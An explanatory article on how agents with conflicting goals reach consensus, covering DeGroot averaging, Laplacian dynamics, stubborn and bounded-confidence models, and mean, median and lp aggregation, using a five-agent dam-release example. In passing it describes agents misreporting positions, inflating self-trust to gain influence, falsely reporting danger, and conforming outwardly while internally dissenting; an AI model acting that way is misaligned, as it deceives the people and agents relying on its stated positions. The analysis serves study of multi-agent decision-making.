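# Consensus among AI agents with conflicting goals: averaging, the centre of mass and forced agreement

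## What does it mean for AI agents with different goals to reach consensus?

Agents reach consensus when they all hold or state the same position, whatever the reason. Engineers have studied consensus for decades because many machines have to act together without a central controller. The sensors in a network must settle on one reading, the drones in a formation on one heading, and the copies of a database on one order of transactions. These machines usually gain nothing from one value over another, so any sensible value works if they all adopt it.

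When AI agents act for different people, however, their clients may want different things. If they do, any common value leaves some clients better off than others. The engineers' methods are obvious candidates here too, especially moving every agent towards the average of all positions. Whether they are suitable depends largely on what the agents disagree about.

### Agents, clients and a dam

In this field, an agent is a system that holds a position, receives information from others and takes part in a joint decision. It may be a sensor that runs one line of arithmetic or a language-model agent, which uses a large language model to produce its messages and choices. An agent's position is what it currently proposes or states, which may be a number, a point in space, a probability or an answer. Its goal determines which outcomes are better or worse for it. The goal can be expressed mathematically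 as a utility function *u*ᵢ(*x*), which gives a number for how good outcome *x* is for agent *i*, or as a loss function, which gives a number for how bad it is. An aggregation rule is a function that turns the agents' positions or preferences into one group decision, such as the arithmetic mean or a majority vote.

An agent's stated position can easily differ from its goal. It may state 50 because its client wants 50, or because it believes 50 is the true value of something. It may also state 50 when it wants 40 and expects the others to bargain it down, or when it has no view and is repeating what everybody else has said.

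*MPAC* (Qian, Fang and Li, 2026), a proposed protocol for coordinating agents, defines a principal as the entity, such as a person or organisation, that an agent acts for and is accountable to. It calls a session multi-principal when at least two independent principals each have an agent in it and no principal has authority over the others' agents. Its examples include two engineers whose coding agents edit the same files, and a family whose agents plan a joint trip and have to reconcile camping with a boutique hotel. If all the agents served one principal, that principal could impose a settlement in any conflict. No single principal can do so when there are several, so a settlement has to come from mutual agreement, an arbitration policy fixed beforehand or an arbiter everyone has accepted. There is also less trust, since an agent may have an incentive to misreport.

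AI agents already act for clients with opposed interests. In Anthropic's *Project Deal* (2026), AI agents spent a week buying and selling the belongings of 69 of the company's employees, with no human intervention once trading began. They struck 186 deals worth just over $4,000. Buyers and sellers want different prices, but a sale needs only two parties, and either can walk away and look for a better offer. In a joint decision, nobody can walk away like this, because the same outcome applies to everyone.

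For example, five agents, each acting for a different client, must choose how much water a dam releases, on a scale of 0 to 100. The dam can release only one amount at a time, and no client has authority over the others. Agent A proposes 20, B and C propose 30, D proposes 40 and E proposes 80. The mean of these proposals is 40, and the median, or middle value, is 30.

### Three meanings of consensus

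In control engineering, consensus is a matter of numbers drawing together. Olfati-Saber, Fax and Murray (2007), in *Consensus and Cooperation in Networked Multi-Agent Systems*, an influential survey, use the word for agreement on some quantity that depends on the state of all the agents. With *x*ᵢ for the value that agent *i* holds and *n* for the number of agents, the condition is

*x*₁ = *x*₂ = … = *x*ₙ.

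A consensus algorithm is the rule that specifies what each agent exchanges with its neighbours on the network. In the simplest version, every agent keeps shifting its value towards its neighbours' values, and in a connected network all of them approach the average of the starting values. For the dam, that average is a release of 40. Olfati-Saber and his co-authors trace the idea to work on groups of human experts in the 1960s, and in particular to the statistician Morris DeGroot.

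The survey also distinguishes two tasks. In an alignment problem, the agents can agree on any common value. In an *f*-consensus problem, they must all arrive at a particular function of their starting values, such as the average, which requires every agent to participate willingly. A single agent that refuses to change its value can draw all the others to it, and if two agents hold to different values, agreement is impossible. Olfati-Saber and colleagues therefore describe cooperation as an agent's consent to reveal its state and follow a common protocol that serves the group's objective. If E's client wants a release of 80, E has a reason to withhold that consent. The survey's guarantees cover only cooperative systems.

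Computer scientists define consensus more strictly. Several computers must agree on one data value even though some may have crashed or may be sending false messages. Every working computer must eventually decide, all working computers must decide on the same value, and that value must depend on what they proposed. Without the last requirement, a protocol that always output "1" would qualify. The hardest case involves Byzantine agents, which may behave arbitrarily because of malice or malfunction. Protocols can tolerate them if there are few enough.

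This framing divides agents into working and faulty ones, with no category for an agent that works correctly and reports honestly but has a different goal. Recent tests on language models have the same gap. Berdoz, Rugli and Wattenhofer (2026), in *Can AI Agents Agree?*, gave language-model agents random starting numbers between 0 and 50 and told them to settle on one. They call the game "no-stake" because no agent benefits from one final number over another. Anand and Pappas (2026), in *Resilient Consensus in Agentic AI*, use a similar game, again with agents that have no preference over the result. The two papers define success differently. Berdoz and colleagues require the common value to be one that an honest agent started with, whereas Anand and Pappas require only that the honest agents finish on the same number. An average would often fail the stricter test, because often no agent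 started with that number. Experiments of this kind can show whether agents are able to coordinate, but not whether the number they agree on is a good one for the people who rely on it.

The third meaning is the everyday one, agreement through discussion. The participants exchange reasons as well as numbers, and revise their views until they share an answer or can at least all accept the same one. Language-model agents do this in multi-agent debate, in which they answer a question, read one another's answers and arguments, and answer again. Unlike with averaging, if E explains the reasons for its 80, the other agents can change their positions because they have learned something.

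Agents can also change their positions because they are in the minority, and from outside this may look the same as being persuaded. In *Silent Dissent*, Ni and Zou (2026) asked whether an agent that gives way to a unanimous majority has changed its mind or only its statement. They used questions with an unstated middle step. For example, naming the capital of the country where the Sagrada Familia stands requires first identifying the country. They read this step from the model's internal activity as it answered, and found that agents that had adopted the majority's answer could still represent the premise behind their original answer. The effect appeared in all four models when the researchers hid the agent's earlier answer from it.

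### Choosing by a rule, and forced agreement

A group can take a single action without its members agreeing. Suppose the five clients accept in advance that the release will be the median of their proposals. The gates then open to 30, while A still proposes 20 and E still proposes 80. Nobody has to revise their proposal, and anyone who reads the record can see that one proposal was far from the rest.

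People often call decisions of this sort "consensus" too, which causes confusion. *Habermolt* (Low, Duys and colleagues, 2026) describes a public platform on which AI agents deliberate on behalf of absent users. Each agent writes an opinion from what it has stored about its user, may draft a candidate statement for the whole group, and ranks all the candidates. The Schulze method, a voting rule, then determines the winner, which the platform calls the "consensus statement". An agent that ranked it near the bottom keeps both its ranking and its opinion. *Models of Consensus for Multiple Agent Systems* (O'Leary, 2013) uses the word for a plain majority. A coordinating agent polls the others on a question with two answers, such as whether a plane should land now, and adopts the answer that most of them give. Both systems use a rule to reach a decision while the agents still disagree.

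Forced agreement, by contrast, is a procedure that keeps agents revising their stated positions, or blocks action, until those positions match. The definition refers to stated positions because the procedure can check only those, and Ni and Zou give a reason to doubt that agents whose statements match always hold the same view.

Agents can be pressured to agree without being threatened. In the game that Berdoz and his co-authors designed, the instructions tell honest agents that they win only if all agents propose the same value, and a group that has not stopped after 50 rounds fails. Anand and Pappas go further and instruct each honest agent to "move your value toward the bulk of the other proposals". This is sound advice when it does not matter which value the agents agree on, but at the dam it would move E away from 80, whatever E's reason for saying 80.

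Waiting for agreement is not neutral either. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Disagreement* (2018) describes a doctor who cannot tell whether surgery or medication is better for a patient. She can suspend judgement, but every day she keeps investigating is a day the patient goes without surgery. Similarly, while the dam's operators wait for five matching numbers, water keeps flowing at the present rate, which suits some clients better than others.

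### Disagreement about facts and disagreement about goals

In *Ethics and Language* (1944), the American philosopher Charles Stevenson drew the distinction that matters most here, between disagreement in belief and disagreement in attitude. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Charles Leslie Stevenson*, people disagree in belief when their beliefs cannot both be true, and in attitude when their wants cannot both be satisfied. A couple disagree in belief if they place their anniversary in different months, and in attitude if one wants a restaurant with music and the other wants a quiet one. In Stevenson's clearest case, a mother does not want her son John to play football because it is dangerous. John agrees with her about the dangers but still wants to play, so further evidence about injuries need not bring them closer to agreement.

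Take a disagreement about facts first. Suppose that the five agents are estimating the current water level behind the dam. There is a true level, *θ*, which does not depend on what any of them thinks, and each agent's position is *θ* plus some error:

*x*ᵢ = *θ* + *e*ᵢ.

Errors in different directions partly cancel when the estimates are combined, and someone can eventually measure the true value. Agreement is a reasonable aim because there is a true answer to agree on. O'Leary points out that when agents disagree on such a question, some of them must be wrong, but complete agreement does not make them right. His figures for a question with two possible answers show how much the result depends on how often each agent is right. If five agents judge independently and each is right 70 per cent of the time, the majority is right about 84 per cent of the time. If each is right only 30 per cent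 of the time, the majority is right about 16 per cent of the time, so it would be better to ask one agent.

Now suppose that the five numbers report what the clients want. Each number is the release *x* at which that client's own utility *u*ᵢ(*x*) is highest, so A's 20 and E's 80 can both be correct. There is no *θ* to estimate, so averaging has no errors to cancel, and if all five agents end up stating 40, A's client still wants 20. *Common Voting Rules as Maximum Likelihood Estimators* (Conitzer and Sandholm, 2012) makes the same distinction about voting. Votes may be noisy estimates of an outcome that is correct independently of the voters, in which case the task is to infer it, or they may express idiosyncratic preferences, in which case the task is to find a compromise that serves the voters' combined welfare. Some compromises are fairer or more efficient than others, but judging that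 requires a standard beyond the agents' agreement on a number.

According to the same Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy article on disagreement, people who disagree over whether to do something can be said to disagree over the truth of a claim, namely that they should do it. The distinction may therefore be only verbal, and "the dam should release 40" may simply be true or false, so that the agents could converge on the truth of it. Even then, the five numbers are poor evidence. A, for example, has reported what its client wants, not its own estimate of the release that would be best for everyone. If the clients had asked their agents to judge the fairest release, the positions would be estimates of a sort, and the case for combining them would be much stronger.

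Real disputes usually contain both kinds of disagreement. Stevenson's example is a wage negotiation in which the union and the company want different wages and may also disagree about how far the cost of living has risen. They could agree on every fact and still dispute the wage. Behaviour does not reveal which kind of disagreement is present. Stevenson imagines an onlooker who sees a chess expert open weakly against a novice. The onlooker cannot tell whether the expert believes the move is strong or knows it is weak and plays it out of charity.

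E's 80 is ambiguous in the same way. E's client may have fields downstream and want more water. If so, 80 is one legitimate claim among five, and the other clients have no reason to change what they want. But E may be the only agent to have seen a sign that the dam is in danger and that the water behind it must be lowered quickly. The 80 is then a minority warning, meaning information held by only one or a few agents that points to an error or danger. Presumably none of the five clients wants the dam to fail, so A, B, C and D would move towards 80 if they knew what E knows, and a release of 40 would be a mistake by every client's standard.

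The other agents cannot tell from the number alone which of these is the case, and the mean is 40 and the median is 30 either way. They would need to know the reason behind the number. They would also need some way to check that reason, because a client who merely wants more water has a motive to have its agent report a danger.

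## How do averaging algorithms bring agents to one value?

In an averaging algorithm, each agent repeatedly replaces its position with a weighted average of its own position and those it receives from others. No agent needs to see the whole network or know the final value in advance. If the network connects the agents well enough, their positions converge to a single value, usually a weighted mean of the starting positions. This often differs from the plain mean, because an agent's connections and the weight others give its position affect how much its starting position counts.

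The method was first used to model people. John French used it in 1956 to describe power relations in groups, and DeGroot presented it in 1974 as a general model of how a group forms a consensus (Martini, Sprenger and Colyvan, *Resolving Disagreement Through Mutual Respect*, 2012). In 1981 the philosopher Keith Lehrer and the mathematician Carl Wagner argued that rational people ought to settle their disagreements by averaging. Engineers working on multi-agent control later rediscovered some of the early models, according to *A Tutorial on Modeling and Analysis of Dynamic Social Networks. Part I* (2017).

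### The DeGroot model

Each agent *i* gives a trust weight *w*ᵢⱼ to every agent *j*, including itself. The weights are never negative, and each agent's weights sum to 1. In every round, agent *i* moves to the weighted average

*x*ᵢ(*t*+1) = *w*ᵢ₁*x*₁(*t*) + *w*ᵢ₂*x*₂(*t*) + … + *w*ᵢₙ*x*ₙ(*t*).

With the weights collected in a matrix *W*, one row for each agent, this becomes *x*(*t*+1) = *W x*(*t*).

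Suppose only A, B and E from the dam example take part, with starting proposals of 20, 30 and 80. A and E can each exchange messages with B but not with each other. Their trust weights are as follows.

| | Weight on A | Weight on B | Weight on E |
|---|---|---|---|
| A's row | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0 |
| B's row | 0.25 | 0.5 | 0.25 |
| E's row | 0 | 0.5 | 0.5 |

In the first round, A moves to 0.5 × 20 + 0.5 × 30 = 25. B moves to 0.25 × 20 + 0.5 × 30 + 0.25 × 80 = 40, and E moves to 0.5 × 30 + 0.5 × 80 = 55. The agents then repeat the calculation with the new numbers and the same weights.

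| Round | A | B | E |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 20 | 30 | 80 |
| 1 | 25 | 40 | 55 |
| 2 | 32.5 | 40 | 47.5 |
| 3 | 36.25 | 40 | 43.75 |
| 4 | 38.125 | 40 | 41.875 |

All three approach 40, although the mean of their starting proposals is 43.3.

After *t* rounds the positions are *W*ᵗ*x*(0), where *W*ᵗ is *W* multiplied by itself *t* times. The entry in row *i* and column *j* of *W*ᵗ is the weight of agent *j*'s starting position in agent *i*'s current one. According to the survey *Recent advances in opinion propagation dynamics* (2020), Berger proved that the agents reach consensus from every starting point if and only if some power of *W* has a column with no zeros. This means that after some number of rounds, at least one agent's starting position must contribute to every agent's position. Here B's column already has no zeros in *W*.

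The condition fails if the network splits into groups that ignore each other, and each group may then settle on its own value. The agents may also never settle. For example, if two agents at 20 and 80 each put all their trust in the other, they swap positions every round. They avoid this if they keep some trust in their own positions.

There is a way to find the consensus value without running the rounds. Take a row of weights *π* that sum to 1 and satisfy *πW* = *π*. The weighted total *πx* then stays the same from round to round, because

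*πx*(*t*+1) = *πWx*(*t*) = *πx*(*t*).

When all the agents hold one value, this total equals that value, since the weights sum to 1. The consensus must therefore be

*π*₁*x*₁(0) + *π*₂*x*₂(0) + … + *π*ₙ*x*ₙ(0).

Each *π*ᵢ is an influence weight, which sets how much agent *i*'s starting position counts toward the final value. In the example, *π* = (0.25, 0.5, 0.25), so the final value is 5 + 15 + 20 = 40.

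The speed of convergence depends on the eigenvalues of *W*. An eigenvalue is the factor by which multiplying by *W* stretches or shrinks a particular pattern of positions. The largest is always 1, and its pattern is the one in which everyone agrees, which further averaging doesn't change. The second largest in absolute value determines how quickly disagreement disappears. For A, B and E it is 0.5, so the distance between A and E halves each round, falling from 60 to less than 1 after six rounds.

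### Influence and the plain mean

For a single agent *j*, *πW* = *π* means that *j*'s influence is the sum of the trust that all agents, including *j*, place in it, weighted by each agent's own influence. Trust from an influential agent therefore adds more than the same trust from a marginal one. B has twice the influence of A or E because both of them rely on it, while B is the only other agent that relies on either of them.

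For the consensus to be the plain mean, every influence weight must be 1/*n*. Substituting 1/*n* for each weight in *πW* = *π* shows that 1/*n* times the sum of each column must equal 1/*n*, so the columns of *W* must sum to 1, as the rows already do. In the example they sum to 0.75, 1.5 and 0.75. If A and E each put 0.75 on themselves and 0.25 on B, while B keeps its weights, every column sums to 1 and the group converges to 43.3. But convergence takes longer, because the distance between A and E now shrinks by only a quarter in each round.

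An agent can also gain influence by trusting itself more. If E puts 0.9 on itself and 0.1 on B, while A and B keep their original weights, the influence weights of A, B and E become 0.125, 0.25 and 0.625, and the consensus rises from 40 to 60. E still reports its position honestly in every round, but moves more slowly than the others. If the five clients of the dam each choose their own agent's weights, they all have a reason to make their agent trust itself more.

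### Sensor networks and vehicles

Engineers often write the algorithm in continuous time. In the form that Olfati-Saber and colleagues analyse, each agent's position changes at the rate

d*x*ᵢ/d*t* = Σⱼ *a*ᵢⱼ(*x*ⱼ − *x*ᵢ),

where *a*ᵢⱼ is the strength of the link through which *i* receives *j*'s position. Each neighbour pulls the agent towards itself, and the pull grows with the distance between them. For the whole network this is d*x*/d*t* = −*Lx*. The matrix *L*, called the graph Laplacian, has each agent's total link strength on its diagonal and −*a*ᵢⱼ everywhere else.

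If every link works equally in both directions, each pull has an equal and opposite counterpart, so the sum of the positions never changes and a connected network converges to the plain mean of the starting positions. One-way links can also lead to the plain mean if every agent can reach every other agent and each agent's incoming and outgoing links have the same total strength.

A digital device instead updates in small steps, *x*(*k*+1) = (*I* − *εL*)*x*(*k*), where *I* is the identity matrix and the step size *ε* must be less than 1 divided by the largest total link strength of any agent. For A, B and E, with links of strength 1 and *ε* = 0.25, this gives the same weights that led to 43.3.

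Fax and Murray used a slightly different rule for vehicles, in which each agent moves towards the average of its neighbours instead of adding up their pulls. With two-way links, an agent's influence under this rule is proportional to its number of neighbours. The original weights for A, B and E, which led to 40, follow this rule, with each agent moving halfway to its neighbours' average. Telling agents to move towards their neighbours therefore leaves someone to decide whether a well-connected agent should count for more. If the agents represent clients, that decision affects what each client gets.

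The layout of the network strongly affects how quickly the agents agree. Their speed depends on the second-smallest eigenvalue of *L*, known as the algebraic connectivity. Olfati-Saber and colleagues report that for 1,000 agents with ten neighbours each, this value can be more than 1,500 times larger in a "small-world" network, which has some long-distance links, than in a regular network, where agents connect only to those nearby.

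With one-way links, some agents may influence others without being influenced in return. If there is exactly one group whose members can all reach one another but receive nothing from outside, its members determine the consensus and everybody else follows. If there are two such groups, they may settle on different values, and agents that hear from both end up somewhere in between. Chebotarev (2010) corrected an error on this point in the survey by Olfati-Saber and his co-authors, in *Comments on "Consensus and Cooperation in Networked Multi-Agent Systems"*. The survey's formula counted every set of mutually reachable agents, including sets that do receive information from outside. Chebotarev's counterexample is a tree in which all information flows from a single root. The formula would imply that no agent in the tree ever moves, when in fact they all converge to the root's position.

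The same mathematics lets vehicles travel in formation, each at a set distance and direction from its neighbours. The designers add a constant to each vehicle's rule, and the vehicles agree on where the formation goes while staying apart. Every vehicle can keep its required spacing because the spacings are compatible. At the dam, A's client wants a release of 20 and E's client wants 80, so no constant will give both their preferred release.

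### Points in space

Averaging also works for positions in a plane or in space, since the agents can average each coordinate separately. *COME TOGETHER* (Barel, Manor and Bruckstein, 2016) surveys ways for mobile robots to gather at one point even if they cannot communicate, remember nothing and share no map. A robot that can see all the others adds up the arrows from itself to each of them and moves in the direction of the sum. The group closes in on its centre of mass, which stays still because each robot's attraction to another is matched by an equal and opposite one. The same holds for any attraction whose strength depends only on distance.

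Charron-Bost, Függer and Nowak (2016), in *Multidimensional Asymptotic Consensus in Dynamic Networks*, propose a different rule for networks whose links may change in every round. Each agent finds the convex hull of its own position and those it has received, which is the smallest convex shape that contains them all. It then moves to the shape's centroid, the point that would be its centre of mass if it were made of uniform material. This point usually differs from the agents' centre of mass, because ten agents at one corner affect the shape no more than one would, and agents inside the hull do not affect it at all.

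On a line, the rule moves each agent to the midpoint between the lowest and highest positions it receives. If all five of the dam's agents see one another's proposals, they go straight to 50, halfway between A's 20 and E's 80, and the proposals of B, C and D make no difference. This is harmless for robots that only need to meet somewhere, but when clients have different goals, it gives all the influence to whoever makes the most extreme demands.

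Engineers accept this because the rule is fast. In a network where any two agents receive from at least one agent in common, each round shrinks the spread of positions along each of *d* coordinates to at most 1 − 1/(*d*+1) of its previous size. This bound is a half on a line and two-thirds in a plane, however many agents there are. When each of *n* agents gives equal weight to everyone it hears from, the bound is 1 − 1/*n*, which weakens as the group grows. In less well-connected networks that keep changing, the number of rounds needed with equal weighting can grow as fast as *n* to the power *n*.

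Charron-Bost and colleagues also require the final position to lie within the convex hull of the starting positions. Taking the midpoint of each coordinate separately can violate this requirement in three or more dimensions. Suppose three agents are dividing a budget among three projects, and each wants to spend all of it on a different project. Their positions are (1, 0, 0), (0, 1, 0) and (0, 0, 1). The coordinate-by-coordinate midpoint is (½, ½, ½), which spends one and a half times the budget. The centroid of the hull is (⅓, ⅓, ⅓).

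### Bregman consensus

All of this relies on ordinary distance and ordinary averages. Soklakov (2026), in *Bregman Consensus*, generalises the DeGroot model to other ways of measuring how far apart two positions are. A Bregman divergence starts from a strictly convex function *F*, one whose graph curves upwards everywhere, and measures the gap between *F*(*x*) and a straight-line prediction of it made from another point *x*′:

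*D*(*x*, *x*′) = *F*(*x*) − *F*(*x*′) − ⟨*x* − *x*′, ∇*F*(*x*′)⟩.

Here ∇*F* is the gradient, or slope, of *F*, and the angle brackets stand for the dot product. The weighted Bregman barycentre is the point with the smallest weighted total divergence from the agents' positions. To calculate it, one applies ∇*F* to each position, takes the ordinary weighted average of the results, and applies the inverse of ∇*F* to that average.

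Soklakov calls an agent "centripetal" if it is always willing to move to this barycentre, using its own trust weights. If all the agents are centripetal and use the same divergence, they converge to a single consensus. This follows because applying ∇*F* turns the procedure into the DeGroot model, so the influence weights are the same *π* and the second-largest eigenvalue of *W* again determines the speed. If *F* is the squared length of *x*, the procedure is already the DeGroot model. Gilardoni and Clayton (1993), in *On Reaching a Consensus*, had earlier found that experts who combine probability distributions by averaging logarithms reach consensus under essentially the same conditions as those who average the probabilities.

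The choice of divergence can change the outcome considerably. With *F*(*x*) = *x* ln *x* − *x*, the slope is ln *x* and the barycentre is a weighted geometric mean. A, B and E, with their original trust weights, would then agree on about 34.6 instead of 40. Their positions and trust in one another don't determine which value is right.

Soklakov also describes the group as a "collective agent" that behaves as if it had its own opinion of each member's ability, given by *π*, even if the members keep their trust weights private. This opinion may differ from every member's own. For instance, A gives E no weight, yet a quarter of the final value comes from E. The theorem also assumes that every agent is willing to move. That is reasonable for agents estimating the same quantity, but a client who wants a release of 80 may have no reason to send a centripetal agent.

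### Models in which disagreement survives

Friedkin and Johnsen changed the DeGroot model so that agents can stay attached to their starting positions. In the notation of *Boundary-Value Friedkin-Johnsen Dynamics and Influence-Based Centralities on Networks* (2026), the update is

*x*(*t*+1) = *SWx*(*t*) + (*I* − *S*)*x*(0),

where *S* is a diagonal matrix holding each agent's susceptibility *s*ᵢ, a number from 0 to 1. An agent with *s*ᵢ = 1 follows the DeGroot rule, and one with *s*ᵢ = 0 never moves. In between, the agent mixes the weighted average of current positions with its own starting position, and it does so again in every round.

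If A, B and E all have a susceptibility of 0.5 and keep their original trust weights, they settle at 25, 35 and 65, closer together than they started but never in agreement. This arguably describes agents with different goals better, since a client's wishes do not fade as its agent goes through rounds of averaging. The group still needs another rule to pick a release.

If only one agent is stubborn, however, it can determine the entire decision, even if it is only partly stubborn. Suppose A and B have a susceptibility of 1 while E keeps 0.5. All three then end up at 80, because E keeps pulling towards 80 and nothing anchors A and B to their starting values.

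In the other well-known model, each agent averages only the positions within a fixed distance of its own, called the confidence bound. The trust weights therefore change as the agents move. In *Opinion dynamics and bounded confidence*, Hegselmann and Krause (2002) compare this model with the DeGroot and Friedkin–Johnsen models and ask when a group reaches consensus, when it polarises into two camps and when it breaks into many.

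With all five of the dam's agents and a bound of 15, A first averages 20, 30 and 30, and moves to 26.7. B and C stay at 30, and D moves from 40 to 33.3. In the next round, these four are all within 15 of one another, so each averages all four values and they meet at 30. E has no other agent in range and stays at 80. With a bound of 60, every agent would have averaged all five values, and the group would have reached 40 in one round.

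E's isolation may be acceptable if its client just wants more water. But if E has seen a sign that the dam is in danger, a rule that discards distant positions keeps the warning from affecting the other four. Combining bounded confidence with stubborn agents makes the outcome harder to predict. *A Tutorial on Modeling and Analysis of Dynamic Social Networks. Part II* (2018) reports simulations in which the number of final clusters depends in counter-intuitive ways on the confidence bound and the number of stubborn agents.

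### Should rational agents average?

Lehrer and Wagner go beyond describing what happens if agents average and argue that rational people who disagree should do so. They interpret the trust weights as respect for one another's expertise, and their argument rests on consistency. They write, as quoted by Martini and colleagues, that "refusing to aggregate is equivalent to assigning everyone else a weight of zero", which Lehrer regards as dogmatism. If you respect a colleague's judgement, it is awkward to keep your own estimate unchanged when that colleague disagrees with you, so you should revise either your estimate or your opinion of the colleague. Averaging revises the estimate, and if some disagreement remains, you should average again for the same reason.

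Martini and his co-authors reply that this is circular, because only someone who already accepts the model has to express their attitude to others as a weight in it. They also argue that even if one round of averaging is reasonable, the next is hard to justify. Once you have taken your colleagues' estimates into account, all you learn from their revised estimates is that they have been averaging too, so averaging again counts the same evidence twice.

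That objection is strongest when every agent can see all the others from the start. In a sparse network, repeated averaging does pass on information, since E's estimate can reach A only through B. But B also gets its own starting estimate back, mixed into the new positions of A and E, and counts it again. If the three agents are estimating the water level and are equally accurate, there is no reason to give B twice the influence of the others.

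Repeated averaging also gives more influence to agents that trust themselves more. E moved the consensus to 60 by raising its trust in itself to 0.9. On a factual question, that would make sense only if E were much more accurate than the others. Martini and colleagues cite research on expert judgement which found that how expert people seem usually doesn't correlate positively with how well they perform. They add that Lehrer and Wagner give no convincing reason to prefer the ordinary average to alternatives such as the geometric average.

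Martini and colleagues think the model works better for disagreements about preferences. Their example is a group of friends choosing a restaurant. Here the weights express how much each person cares about satisfying the others, so there is no need to show that averaging leads to the truth. Repetition is also useful, because if one friend keeps holding out for Thai food, the others learn that her preference is stronger than theirs and give it more consideration. She might instead be stubborn because she does not care what the others want, but Martini and colleagues do not think this affects whether the procedure is rational.

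This defence depends on the friends caring about one another and wanting a genuine consensus, which the paper explicitly assumes. It is much less convincing when the agents' clients are rivals. A client who does not care what the others want can then gain by telling its agent not to compromise, and the others have no friendship that would make them content to give way. If no client cares about the others' preferences, each agent should give the others zero weight, and no agent will change its position.

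## What does the centre of mass optimise?

The centre of mass is the point with the smallest total squared distance from the agents' positions. It is therefore the best outcome for the group as a whole if each client's loss grows with the square of the distance from what it wants, at the same rate for all clients. Clients' losses often follow a different pattern, and then another outcome serves them better. Sometimes the centre of mass is worse for everybody than any of the original proposals.

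### Mean, median and midrange

If the dam releases *x*, the total squared distance from the five proposals is

*S*(*x*) = Σᵢ (*x* − *x*ᵢ)².

The slope of this function is 2Σᵢ(*x* − *x*ᵢ). It is zero only where the differences above and below *x* cancel out, which happens at the mean, *m*. Rearranging the total gives

*S*(*x*) = *S*(*m*) + *n*(*x* − *m*)²,

so any move away from the mean adds *n* times the square of the move. At 40, the squared distances are 400, 100, 100, 0 and 1,600, or 2,200 in all. At the median of 30, the total is 5 × 10² higher.

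The median minimises the plain total distance. Raising the release from 30 to 31 would move it one unit closer to D and E but one unit further from A, B and C. Lowering it would move it closer only to A.

The midrange, halfway between the lowest and highest proposals, minimises the largest distance. A release of 50 is 30 away from both A and E, and any other release is more than 30 away from one of them.

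| Release | Total squared distance | Total distance | Largest distance |
|---|---|---|---|
| 30 (median) | 2,700 | 70 | 50 |
| 40 (mean) | 2,200 | 80 | 40 |
| 50 (midrange) | 2,700 | 110 | 30 |

The rules also differ in how they respond to an outlier. If E proposed 100 instead of 80, the median would stay at 30, but the mean would rise to 44 and the midrange to 60.

In two or more dimensions, squared distance is the sum of the squared differences along each coordinate, so the same argument applies to each coordinate and gives the centroid. If some agents count for more than others, the weighted mean minimises the weighted sum of squared distances. The DeGroot model's final value, for example, minimises squared distances weighted by the agents' influence.

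When the positions are estimates of a fact, the choice between these rules depends on how the errors are distributed. The mean is the most likely true value if the errors follow a bell curve of the same width for every agent, while the median does better if large errors are fairly common. Past estimates can show which case applies. When the positions are what clients want, the choice depends on how much each client loses and whose losses should count most.

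### The ℓp family

All three rules belong to one family, which minimises

(Σᵢ *w*ᵢ|*x* − *x*ᵢ|ᵖ)^(1/*p*)

for some number *p* of at least 1, where *w*ᵢ is the weight of agent *i*. Setting *p* = 1 gives the median, *p* = 2 gives the mean, and the midrange is the limit as *p* goes to infinity. The larger *p* is, the more the furthest agents count. For the dam, *p* = 3 gives a release of about 45.7.

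In *Towards Pluralistic Value Alignment* (2022), Lera-Leri, Bistaffa and colleagues use this family to combine value systems. A value system here records how strongly someone prefers one moral value to another, and how far they think an action promotes each value. They built one for each of 34 European countries from survey data, using two values, religiosity and permissiveness. They took a country's preference for religiosity to be the share of its people who call religion important, which ranged from 0.22 in Czechia to 0.94 in Georgia.

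With every country weighted equally, the combined preference for religiosity was 0.504 at *p* = 1 and 0.580, the midpoint between Czechia and Georgia, at infinity. Weighting countries by population lowered the figure at *p* = 1 to 0.444, because large countries such as Germany and France lean towards permissiveness. The figure at infinity stayed at 0.580 because the weights drop out of the formula there. With population weights, the choice of *p* therefore determined which value Europe as a whole preferred.

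Lera-Leri and colleagues call *p* = 1 "utilitarian", meaning that it maximises total welfare, and *p* = ∞ "egalitarian". The "utilitarian" label is right only if people's losses are proportional to distance. If their losses grow with the square of distance, the utilitarian choice is *p* = 2.

*Finding our common moral values* (Abia, Serramia and Alonso, 2025) recommends *p* = 1 when opinions are fairly uniform, or when the organisers want to limit the effect of outliers, such as a small group trying to undermine the process. It favours a high *p* when a minority has a lot at stake. For instance, replacing stairs with ramps greatly helps people who need ramps but may win too few votes in a city's participatory budget.

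However, a high *p* gives more weight to unusual positions, and unusualness is a poor measure of need. At the dam, a high *p* pulls the release towards 80 by the same amount whether E's client is about to lose a harvest or wants to fill an ornamental lake.

### When does the mean maximise welfare?

Suppose that client *i* loses *c*ᵢ(*x* − *x*ᵢ)² from a release of *x*. The number *c*ᵢ is the curvature of the loss and sets how steeply it rises. The total loss is smallest at

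Σᵢ *c*ᵢ*x*ᵢ / Σᵢ *c*ᵢ,

which is a mean weighted by curvature. It equals the plain mean if all the curvatures are the same. If E's client has a curvature of 4 while the others have 1, the best release is 440/8 = 55. The total loss there is 5,200, compared with 7,000 at the plain mean.

With three or more agents and smooth losses, equal quadratic losses are the only kind for which the plain mean is best wherever the agents' positions happen to lie. (With two agents, the midpoint is best for any symmetrical loss they share, provided it is convex, meaning that it never bends downwards.)

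Losses can also have thresholds. Suppose E's client needs a release of at least 70 to irrigate its fields and gets no benefit from anything smaller, while the other four still have squared losses with a curvature of 1. Their combined loss is 200 at a release of 30, 600 at 40 and 6,600 at 70. If E's client's loss from a failed harvest is more than 6,400, the best release is 70. Otherwise it is 30. A release of 40 is never best, because it gives the other four a larger loss than 30 does and is still too small to irrigate the fields.

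Each of the five numbers the agents propose gives the point where a client's loss is lowest, but not the shape of the loss around that point.

### Minimising the agents' actual losses

Distributed optimisation uses the whole loss function. Nedić and Ozdaglar, in *Distributed subgradient methods for multi-agent optimization* (2009), study agents that each know only their own loss *f*ᵢ and must find the *x* that minimises the sum of all the losses. Nedić, Olshevsky and colleagues (2008), in *Distributed Subgradient Methods and Quantization Effects*, write the rule for each agent as

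*x*ᵢ(*k*+1) = Σⱼ *a*ᵢⱼ*x*ⱼ(*k*) − *α* *d*ᵢ(*k*).

The sum is the averaging step, with *a*ᵢⱼ as the trust weights. The last term moves the agent downhill on its own loss, where *d*ᵢ is the slope of *f*ᵢ at the agent's current position and *α* is the step size. For a loss with a sharp corner, such as plain distance, *d*ᵢ is a subgradient, which generalises the slope. The agents exchange only their positions, so they never have to reveal their losses.

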